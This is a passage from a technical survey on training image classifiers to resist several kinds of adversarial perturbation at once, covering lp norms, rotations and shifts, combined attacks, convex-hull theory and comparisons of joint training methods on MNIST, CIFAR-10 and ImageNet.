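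Shift invariance doesn't always reduce resistance to small pixel noise. On artificial data made of sine and cosine waves, with 50 examples per class, fooling a shift-invariant network took an average ℓ2 change of 0.27, against 0.13 for a fully connected one. On random perpendicular vectors, it took 0.03 for the shift-invariant network and 0.11 for the fully connected one. Every shift of a wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so a shift-invariant network has no new directions to fit. Shifts of a random vector point in many new directions, which Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest bring the classes closer together.

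### When the pixel budget is too large

A large enough pixel budget causes a different problem, because it allows changes that alter what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by up to 0.4 per pixel to make them look like other digits, and asked people to label the results. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 images altered automatically and 44 of 50 altered by hand.

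One network provably classified at least 87% of the test images correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but agreed with people's answers on only 63% of them. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy uses the original label even after the digit has changed.

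Tramèr and colleagues use an example distribution to explain how such a network can do well on ordinary test data. One coordinate, equal to 1/2 or −1/2, determines the true label. Another, equal to 1 or −1, agrees with the label in almost all of the collected data but does not determine it. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99 on that data, but its prediction stays the same when a change to the first coordinate reverses the true label.

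In this case the problem is the perturbation set, since a good classifier should change its answer. The theorem about moving x₀ assumes that both perturbation sets preserve the true label. Experiments may involve both problems, though. At a budget of 0.3, which Tramèr and Boneh use for MNIST, the automatic method still changed the label of 21 out of 100 images.

Enlarging the pixel budget does not cover rotations and shifts either. Shifting a digit by one pixel can change the edge of a stroke from 0 to 1, which would require an ℓ∞ budget of 1, but a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained networks on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted, then attacked with ℓ∞ noise. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large ℓ∞ budgets still did worse than an undefended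 network.

### Compromises

Kamath and colleagues found that a network trained for one kind of robustness and then the other loses the first while learning the second. They propose a curriculum that applies ℓ∞ attacks to randomly transformed images and gradually strengthens both the attacks and the transformations. They report that this balances the two kinds of robustness better than simpler ways of combining them. Their stated aim is to get close to the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

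Sun, Li and Lin (2021) pursue the same aim in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* by adjusting the weights of four losses during training. The losses cover clean images, pixel noise, rotations with shifts, and local warps that move neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, each averaged over several attack strengths.

| Training | Pixel noise | Local warps | Rotations and shifts |
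|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Against pixel noise | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| All losses, equal weights | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| All losses, Pareto weights | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

Training against pixel noise greatly improved resistance to local warps, so the conflict doesn't extend to every geometric change. Sun and colleagues examined which pixels most affect each network's output and found that the network trained against pixel noise relied on a few pixels around the object's outline, while the one trained against rotations and shifts relied on many pixels across the image. This resembles the choice between one strong coordinate and many weak ones. But the study's rotation attack follows gradients, a method Engstrom and colleagues had found unreliable. Sun and colleagues argue that adding local warps to the attack makes the loss smoother.

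The Pareto weights improve on equal weights by at most two points in the table, and the network remains far less robust to pixel noise than the specialist. In a further experiment with stronger pixel attacks, Sun and colleagues varied how much robustness the training required. Raising this setting from 3.7 to 4.2 increased the pixel-noise score from 58.7 to 65.2, but lowered the rotation score from 67.6 to 52.0 and clean accuracy from 79.7% to 61.5%. At 4.2, the network still scored slightly higher than equal weighting on both kinds of robustness and five points higher on clean accuracy. Better weights can recover some accuracy lost to a poor balance, but beyond that they only determine how much of one kind of performance is given up for another.

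## Does resisting two types separately protect against their combinations?

Union risk assumes that the adversary applies only one type of change to each image. A real attacker could combine them, for example by rotating a photograph slightly and then adding a little pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh model such mixtures with an affine adversary, who uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, choosing β between 0 and 1 for each input. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 and β = 1/4, this adversary could shift every coordinate by 1/255 and distribute a further 1500/255 of change over a few of them. Setting β to 0 or 1 recovers the two original attacks, so the affine adversary is at least as strong as the union adversary.

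### Two norms and a linear classifier

Against a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks gains nothing. Let D₁ be the most that the first attack can lower the margin with its full budget, and D₂ the most that the second can. Each is a budget times a dual norm, so an attack with a fraction β of its budget does a fraction β of the damage. The effects of two changes on a linear score add up, so the affine adversary lowers the margin by at most

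βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂.

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one. Any input that survives both attacks separately also survives every mixture of them, whatever the data look like.

A similar argument gives protection against norms that nobody trained for. Suppose a linear classifier has margin m on some input and withstands ℓ1 changes of size ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes of size ε∞. Then m is at least ε₁‖w‖∞ and also at least ε∞‖w‖₁. Multiplying the two conditions gives

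m² ≥ ε₁ε∞ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ ≥ ε₁ε∞ ‖w‖₂².

The second step, a case of Hölder's inequality, holds because each squared weight is at most its absolute value times the largest absolute weight. Taking square roots shows that the classifier withstands every ℓ2 change of size up to √(ε₁ε∞).

For the CIFAR-10 budgets above, this is √(2000/255 × 4/255), or about 0.35. The ℓ1 guarantee alone would give only 0.14, because an ℓ2 change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, uses up the ℓ1 budget. The table shows how close the combined guarantee is to the actual ℓ2 radius for classifiers that weight some coordinates 1 and the rest 0, with margins just large enough to resist both attacks.

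| Coordinates with weight 1 | Damage from ℓ1 | Damage from ℓ∞ | ℓ2 change withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.84 | 0.02 | 7.84 |
| 100 | 7.84 | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 7.84 | 7.84 | 0.35 |
| 3,072 | 7.84 | 48.2 | 0.87 |

The worst case is a classifier that uses exactly 500 coordinates, the ratio of the two budgets. It is equally vulnerable to both attacks and has no extra ℓ2 robustness.

### The convex hull, and why the boundary has to be flat

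Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, prove the general result. They consider the convex hull of the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball, which contains both balls and every point on a straight line between them. These are also exactly the changes available to the affine adversary. If neither ball contains the other, the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the hull has radius

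ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. At the budgets above the ratio is 500, so α is zero and the formula for p = 2 reduces to √(ε₁ε∞). When the ratio isn't a whole number, the exact radius is slightly larger than the square root.

Unlike this formula, Croce and Hein's formula for the union of the two balls, without the points in between, includes the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has a radius of 0.142. At the same budgets, that radius would shrink to 0.026 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, while the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull would still have a radius of 0.35.

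A classifier gets the larger radius only if it is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, throughout the hull. Its decision boundary is then flat, so if both balls lie on one side, every line segment between them does too, and so does the whole hull. A curved boundary can avoid both balls and still cut into the space between them. For example, a change that moves one coordinate by slightly more than 4/255 and every other coordinate by slightly more than 0.65/255 lies just outside both balls, with an ℓ2 size of about 0.142. A curved classifier that withstands every change in the two balls may still fail on this one.

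On the distribution with one strong coordinate x₀ and many weak ones, Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier with a curved boundary can lose all the robustness it gained from the curve. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3, where η is the mean of a weak coordinate for positive inputs, their combined classifier keeps its union risk below 35%. The affine adversary uses a third of the ℓ1 budget, which is just enough to set x₀ to zero. It then uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget, which is η, to move the mean of every weak coordinate to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so every classifier has a risk of at least 50%. This also explains why no linear classifier had a union risk below 50% at these budgets, since any that did would have resisted the affine adversary too.

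Many neural networks fall between the two cases. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the input space into regions with flat sides and is affine within each. Croce and Hein's radius therefore applies if the decision boundary and the sides of the region around an input are all far enough from that input in both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ norm. They add a training penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images.

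With budgets of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, Croce and Hein proved that the union risk of their CIFAR-10 network was at most 64.6%. Attacks succeeded on 63.8% of the images, so the bound is nearly exact. But the network already misclassified 47.0% of unaltered images. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training on all three norms misclassified only 35.4% of unaltered images, and attacks succeeded on 57.1%, but the available methods couldn't certify its robustness on any image.

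*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* takes the hull result further than the proof allows.

This 2021 paper uses budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The union of these two balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.22, while their convex hull contains one of radius 0.61. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fits inside the hull, so an affine classifier that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations within these budgets also resists ℓ2 perturbations of that size. The paper calls the same conclusion "at least plausible" for a ReLU network, and its training uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

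### Why rotation plus noise is stronger

The weighted average depends on damage shrinking in proportion to the budget, which doesn't happen with rotations and shifts. If moving an object by one pixel already does the most harm a shift can do, an adversary with a three-pixel budget can move it by one pixel and use the rest of the budget for noise.

Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a variant of their distribution where x₀ is normally distributed and the spatial adversary can move it to any of N places. For N above 2, a linear classifier's risk under the affine adversary is strictly higher than its union risk if all its weights are positive and the largest is on x₀.

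The proof constructs a positive input that is misclassified only when the two attacks are mixed. In units where the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by 1, this input has a score of 1.1. Its coordinates are arranged so that swapping x₀ with its nearest neighbour also lowers the score by 1, and no other swap lowers it more. Neither attack alone can therefore bring the score below zero. But the swap involves only two of the N positions, so with N = 49 it uses 2/49 of the spatial budget and leaves 47/49 of the noise budget. The swap and the remaining noise together lower the score by 1.96, to −0.86.

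Inputs very close to this one fail in the same way, which is why the risk is strictly higher. The theorem gives no estimate of how common such inputs are, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### The tests of 2019

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of two attacks was worse for each image, then attacked them with mixtures of the two. To mix rotation with noise, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, added an ℓ∞ attack with a fraction 1 − β of its full budget, and kept the worst result. To mix ℓ∞ with ℓ1, they updated the two perturbations in turn. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

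| Dataset and attacks | Union | Affine adversary | Share of robust images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-shift | 83.8% | 62.6% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-shift | 65.7% | 56.0% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 5% |

The linear theory predicts this ordering. Tramèr and Boneh take the last row as a sign that networks are close to linear near the data, and describe mixtures of ℓp attacks as no stronger than the union. But this network lost about 31 images, when an exactly linear one would have lost none. Its boundary may bend slightly between the two balls, or the mixed attack may have succeeded on some images only because it was another attempt. Tramèr and Boneh left out the ℓp mixture on MNIST, where gradient masking made the attacks unreliable.

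### Attacks that spend every budget in full

Most later work on combined attacks drops the rule that the fractions must add up to 1 and lets each component use its whole budget. Even for two norms and a linear classifier, the damage is then D₁ + D₂ instead of a weighted average. The earlier example classifier put a weight of 1 on a single coordinate and had a margin of 1. With ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 each, the affine adversary can lower that margin only to 0.5, but two full attacks lower it to zero. Using both budgets in full is the same as doubling them and setting β to one half, so a linear classifier that resists each attack at twice its budget also resists the full combination.

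Several papers prove that combining attacks lets an adversary produce images that no single one of those attacks could. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) combines ℓ∞ noise with small local movements of pixels. Movement has little effect in a flat patch of sky, where neighbouring pixels look alike, but at a sharp edge it can change a pixel far more than the noise budget allows. In an image with both kinds of area, the combined attack can therefore add noise to the sky and make large changes at the edge, which neither attack could do alone.

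*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proves the same for noise combined with lightening or darkening the whole image. If the adversary may darken by 10% and add noise of 0.03, a pixel of 0.8 can fall to 0.69, compared with 0.72 from darkening alone and 0.77 from noise alone. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) gives a similar proof for an attack on face-swapping software. But a larger set of reachable images doesn't by itself mean more errors. For example, the convex hull of the two balls is larger than their union, but a linear classifier makes no more errors on the hull than on the union.

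Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured the errors for chains of up to six changes: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise. The order matters because each change acts on the result of the one before. For example, multiplying a pixel of 0.4 by 1.5 and then subtracting 0.2 gives 0.4, while the reverse order gives 0.3. Their attack therefore searches for the most damaging order and strengths. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for three networks with the same architecture.

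| Training | Clean | Five changes without noise, random order | Same five, chosen order | All six, chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 59.7 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 87.0 | 31.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Against composite attacks | 82.1 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

The network trained against ℓ∞ noise did worse than the ordinary one on the five changes without noise, and its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. Training on the combinations helped a great deal, but the full attack still succeeded on nearly four in five images.

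On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Under a hue attack alone, the ordinary network and the one trained on composite attacks scored almost the same, 50.9% and 51.0%. With all five non-noise changes combined, they scored 21.1% and 38.9%, so a test on hue alone would not have shown the difference. Adding ℓ∞ noise lowered the scores to 0.0% and 11.8%. This last drop reflects the strength of the noise attack itself as well as any effect of combining it with the others.

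Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading ℓ∞-robust networks under a standard ℓ∞ attack and under two versions of their own attack, one applying perturbations in a random order and the other in a chosen order. The ℓ∞ ranking had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with the other two, which they take as evidence that ℓp tests give an incomplete picture. However, the rankings under the two versions of their own attack had a correlation of 0.16 with each other. With ten networks of similar quality, much of the disagreement may be noise.

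Rowe and colleagues studied ℓ∞ noise composed with rotations and shifts, and found the combination difficult for a linear classifier too. Their best joint training method matched specialised networks only when the noise was added on top of a rotation or shift. Some newer methods still perform poorly on the union, an easier problem in which each attack uses only one type of perturbation. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) report that their most balanced network reached 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ noise and 37.4% under a colour attack.

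Combinations also arise without an adversary, as when a camera shakes in the dark. Training on every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) uses six corruptions, which can be chained in 1,950 ways without repeating any. It trains networks only on clean images and single corruptions, then tests them on 160 of these chains.

*SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the spatial layout of scenes, uses six mixtures of image degradations modelled on real conditions, such as night capture and hazy long-range views. Each mixture has one main degradation at the usual strength and others at a milder level. The base model averaged 37.0% accuracy on these mixtures. Training on degraded images improved its results, especially for hazy views, compressed portraits and motion combined with defocus.

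## How close can one trained network come to resisting several types at once?

A network has to resist each type of perturbation even when an adversary can't mix them. The methods that try to train one network to do this all extend adversarial training to more than one attack. They differ in how many attacks they run on each batch of training images, which largely determines how much computation they need, and in how they use the results.

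### Which attacks to train on

The two simplest methods come from Tramèr and Boneh, and both run every attack on every training image. The "max" strategy then trains on the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2 under an ℓ∞ attack and 1.5 under an ℓ1 attack. Max trains only on the ℓ1 version, while avg trains to reduce the mean of the two losses, 0.85. Max is therefore meant to lower union risk, and avg to lower average risk. Both require computation that grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

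Both strategies also need a fast ℓ1 attack. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, so an attack that uses it is slow. Tramèr and Boneh's attack changes every coordinate whose gradient is in the top few per cent. When they kept that percentage fixed, the network overfitted to the attack and didn't become robust in general, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20%.

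Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, draw one attack at random for each training batch, so a training step takes the same amount of computation however many attacks there are. They conjecture that training has to cover all the attacks over time but needn't apply them all at once. Their full method adds a second network, which learns to produce noisy images that make the classifier more robust when it trains on them. Training also penalizes differences between the classifier's predictions on the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

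Maini and colleagues (2020) combine the norms within a single attack. At each iteration, their attack computes the gradient once, tries the steepest step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. If the gradient is (3, 1, −0.5), the ℓ∞ step moves all three coordinates by the same amount, the ℓ2 step moves them in proportion to the gradient, and the ℓ1 step moves only the one or few coordinates with the largest gradients. With three norms, this takes about twice as much computation as an attack using one norm, because the three trial steps share one gradient computation.

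In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein train without ℓ2 attacks because a linear classifier that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also resists fairly large ℓ2 changes. Each batch uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack. When they adapt an existing network, they choose each attack with a probability proportional to the network's recent error rate under it. If the error rates were 90% under ℓ1 and 50% under ℓ∞, about 64% of the batches would use ℓ1 attacks.

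Adapting a network in this way can greatly reduce the robustness it already has. Croce and Hein trained a large ℓ∞-robust network on ℓ1 attacks alone for three epochs (passes through the training images). Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh try to prevent such losses. They train on the worse of the two attacks, as max does. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, they add a penalty that grows with the difference between its predictions for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of the image.

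RAMP also tries to preserve clean accuracy. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares how each layer has changed in the two copies. If a layer's two changes point in broadly the same direction, RAMP mixes part of the clean change into the update. The method takes more compute than Croce and Hein's but less than max.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of the network for each norm. A shared network slowly follows a weighted average of the copies' parameters, and all the copies periodically restart from it. The two-norm version covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2, for which the theory predicts a milder conflict than for ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

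### The results of 2019

Tramèr and Boneh compare a joint network with specialists, each trained against a single attack. The lowest accuracy that any specialist achieves under its own attack is the ceiling for the joint network. A joint network would reach this ceiling if it matched each specialist's accuracy under that specialist's attack, and if every image it misclassified under an easier attack were also misclassified under the hardest one. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of 1,000 test images. The joint networks were trained with the max strategy.

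| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling | Union accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-shift | 71.0 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-shift | 91.4 | 83.8 | 7.6 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 19.4 |

The CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1, both smaller than those common now, so later scores aren't comparable with these.

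In the first row, the joint network resisted the ℓ1 attack on 62.5% of the images, 3.7 points below the ℓ1 specialist. The remaining 1.4 points of the gap come from images that withstood the ℓ1 attack but not the ℓ∞ attack. Few images fell into this group because most were robust to both attacks or to neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

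### Why training failed on MNIST

The large gap in the last row has a cause of its own. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and a network can exploit this to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of an ℓ∞-trained network, they found that three filters dominated it, each of which applied one of two functions to a pixel value x:

max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7)),

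where α is a positive constant. An ℓ∞ attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where both functions are still zero. These filters therefore block nearly all of the noise in the background.

An ℓ1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, which takes them well past both thresholds. But a gradient-based attack can't identify which pixels to change, because both functions are flat at x = 0. Their gradient there is zero, and raising a black pixel slightly doesn't change the loss. Attacks that don't use gradients can still find the errors, as the accuracies under ℓ2 changes of up to 2 show.

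| Training | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | Worst of all ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Against ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 (max) | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Under the gradient attack alone, the ℓ∞-trained network seems to resist ℓ2 changes better than the ℓ2-trained network. Adversarial training uses the same kind of attack, so errors the attack misses count as robustness during training. The joint network learned thresholds that stop ℓ∞ changes and also keep the training attacks from finding many of its ℓ1 and ℓ2 errors. The ℓ2-trained network could have lowered its training loss in the same way, but its training happened to reach a different, much more robust solution.

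Part of the 19.4-point gap therefore comes from a training signal that failed to expose the network's mistakes, rather than from a conflict between the three kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several norms, but either would take a lot of computation.

### Union accuracy at the usual budgets

Most later work on CIFAR-10 uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The table compares methods at these budgets on an 18-layer network trained from scratch. The last row is from Jiang and Singh, and the other figures are from Croce and Hein. Accuracies are in per cent. The last column gives the time per epoch relative to training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, which Croce and Hein measured while fine-tuning the same architecture.

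| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | – |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Random attack | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 3.2 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| Combined steps (Maini) | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
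| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 | – |

All the joint methods do far better than a specialist, and the differences among them are small. Training on one random attack per batch gives almost the same results as avg in a third of the time. Max gains about four points of union accuracy over avg but loses about four points of clean accuracy. RAMP's 0.6-point lead over max in union accuracy is no larger than the variation between training runs. With a weaker penalty, RAMP ties with max at 44.0% union accuracy and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy, which may be more useful than the 0.6-point lead.

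The ceiling here is the ℓ∞ specialist's 48.1%. The best joint network falls 3.5 points short, reaching 93% of the ceiling, compared with 92% for the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 in 2019.

To get these numbers, Jiang and Singh used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while Croce and Hein used two of the four, which they considered accurate enough for adversarially trained networks. Even AutoAttack can miss errors. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of attacks that matched or outperformed it under ℓ1 perturbations on all 13 defences they tested, so some published ℓ1 and union accuracies may be too high. They also found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the rankings when they varied the ℓ2 budget.

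Max has higher union accuracy than random-attack training or training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but its average accuracy over the three norms is lower, at 53.4% compared with 54.2% for each of the other two.

### Larger networks and other budgets

Croce and Hein found that a network already robust to one norm needs only a few more epochs of training to become fairly robust to all three. For a very large CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data, three epochs raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Jiang and Singh reached 53.3% from the same starting point. The gap to the ceiling is larger here than for the small networks in the table, because the original network had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. This doesn't show that the conflict is worse for larger networks, since the small ones trained on several attacks from the beginning and this one was fine-tuned for only three epochs. Croce and Hein found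 that more epochs steadily raised union accuracy.

On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1, ℓ1 attacks are the hardest to resist. Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, reached 29.1% union accuracy with a small transformer. That is about five points below the 33.9% ℓ1 accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for the same transformer after an epoch of training on ℓ1 attacks alone. Comparisons between the two papers are rough, however. For a 50-layer network, Jiang and Singh report 20.9% with RAMP and 17.8% with Croce and Hein's method, but Croce and Hein reported 21.7% for their own method.

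Whether it is safe to leave out ℓ2 attacks depends on the budgets. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, far beyond the 0.61 that the linear theory guarantees at the usual ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets. Training from scratch on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone gave 25.5% union accuracy at this larger budget, while max and RAMP, which both used ℓ2 attacks, gave 35.6% and 37.1%.

Croce and Hein tested the linear prediction more directly. They fine-tuned networks with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets that had the same product, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. Under the linear theory, every pair guarantees the same ℓ2 radius, while the radius guaranteed for a classifier of any shape varies from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' ℓ2 robustness was similar for all the pairs, as the linear theory predicts.

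### Twenty-one attacks

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the list to 21 attacks. Besides the three norms, it includes 18 "semantic" attacks, such as adversarially chosen fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. To measure how the attacks interact, they fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on 11 of them in sequence, for three epochs each. Before and after each stage, they measured accuracy under all 11 attacks. The table gives the sum of the 11 changes for each stage, in percentage points.

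| Attack used for training | Total change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | +71.1 |
| ℓ1 | +57.9 |
| ℓ∞ | +30.3 |
| ℓ2 | +19.8 |
| Elastic warping | −3.5 |
| Blur | −5.6 |
| Fog | −21.5 |
| Snow | −37.9 |
| Pixelation | −50.4 |
| JPEG compression | −99.1 |
| Wood-grain patterns | −118.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on ℓp attacks helps against most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks tends to reduce ℓp robustness. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under six of the eight semantic attacks, but training on ℓ2 attacks did so for only four. Training on Gabor noise, a semantic attack, was an exception to the second pattern and raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 26.1 points. Between the two norms, ℓ∞ training raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but ℓ2 training lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points.

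Mutual exclusivity can't explain this asymmetry, because it is a property of the pair of attacks and doesn't depend on which one the network trains on. The order of training may explain some of it, since each stage starts from the network that the previous stages produced. Three epochs may also be too few for stable results. Training on pixelation lowered accuracy even under pixelation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to drift in the network's parameters. Different attacks pull the parameters in conflicting directions, so training on a new attack can move them away from values that resisted the earlier ones, and training too long on one attack makes the drift worse. Suppose a network switches to a new attack and its parameters move a distance s. For small moves, the change in average risk is at most about

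−g s cos ψ + ½ λ s²,

where g is the length of the average risk's gradient, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the new attack's risk, and λ is the largest curvature of the average risk. With g = 1, cos ψ = 0.5 and λ = 10, a move of 0.05 lowers the average risk by at least 0.0125. A move of 0.2 could raise it by as much as 0.1. The formula gives an upper limit, so a long move isn't always harmful, but it supports changing attacks often.

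Their own method therefore picks a new attack for every batch. It favours attacks whose loss has been falling quickly and whose use has coincided with falling losses under other attacks, and it gives a bonus to attacks it has rarely tried. They compared it with simpler methods by fine-tuning 18-layer networks for ten epochs and testing them with AutoAttack at the usual ℓp budgets. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the three norms together carry the same total weight as the 18 semantic attacks, and times averaged over three datasets.

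| Training | Clean accuracy | Weighted average robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack | 84.6% | 51.4% | 2,387 |
| Wang and colleagues' choice | 85.3% | 51.8% | 2,408 |
| All attacks, avg | 84.6% | 51.5% | 47,241 |

With 21 attacks, avg takes about twenty times as long as choosing an attack at random and is no more accurate. The more careful choice of attack gains 0.4 points over random choice, about as much as results vary between runs.

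Adding the 18 semantic attacks also did little harm to ℓp robustness. Accuracy averaged over the three norms was 52.9% to 54.0% for every method Wang and colleagues tested. Croce and Hein obtained 52.8% to 53.7% when they fine-tuned the same architecture on ℓp attacks alone. These averages don't show how many images withstand every attack.

### How much of the gap is a conflict?

A joint network can fall short of the ceiling even if the two kinds of robustness don't conflict. The ceiling assumes that failures under the two attacks overlap as much as possible, which needn't be true for real images. The CIFAR-10 specialists of 2019 had accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%. If a single network matched both but its failures under the two attacks were independent, its union accuracy would be only 47%.

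The ceiling is also not a limit on what classifiers can do, because the specialists still make many errors. At the usual budgets, the small ℓ∞ specialist fails on 51.9% of images, and the best joint network, which must also resist ℓ1 and ℓ2, has a failure rate only 3.5 percentage points higher. Better training against ℓ∞ alone could raise union accuracy by more than closing that gap would.

The joint CIFAR-10 networks of 2019 also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, and the gap in these experiments appeared on new images. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the perfect training accuracy to memorisation, which would not help in the setting of their impossibility theorem, where attacked images from opposite classes look the same.

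Even so, some evidence points to a real trade-off. At the usual budgets, no joint method matches the ℓ∞ specialist under ℓ∞ attack or the ℓ1 specialist under ℓ1 attack. The gap also depends on the budgets in roughly the way the theory predicts. When Jiang and Singh reduced the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 2/255 and kept the other two, RAMP's union accuracy rose to 59.1%, almost equal to the 59.5% of Croce and Hein's ℓ1 specialist, which had the same architecture and ℓ1 budget. The smaller ℓ∞ ball still doesn't fit inside the ℓ1 ball, since a change of 2/255 in every coordinate has an ℓ1 size of 24, twice the budget.

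## Does the conflict lie in the data, the model class, the sample or the training?

A network trained against two attacks can fall short of the specialists for four reasons. The table gives a test for each.

| Source of the conflict | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No classifier of any kind resists both attacks | Look for inputs from different classes that allowed changes can make identical |
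| Model class | Some classifier resists both, but none of the chosen type does | Compare the best classifier of that type with the best of any type |
| Sample | A suitable classifier of that type exists, but finding it takes more data | Compare the risk on training inputs with the risk on new ones, then add data |
| Training | The data are sufficient, but training settles on something worse | Construct a better classifier from the same data |

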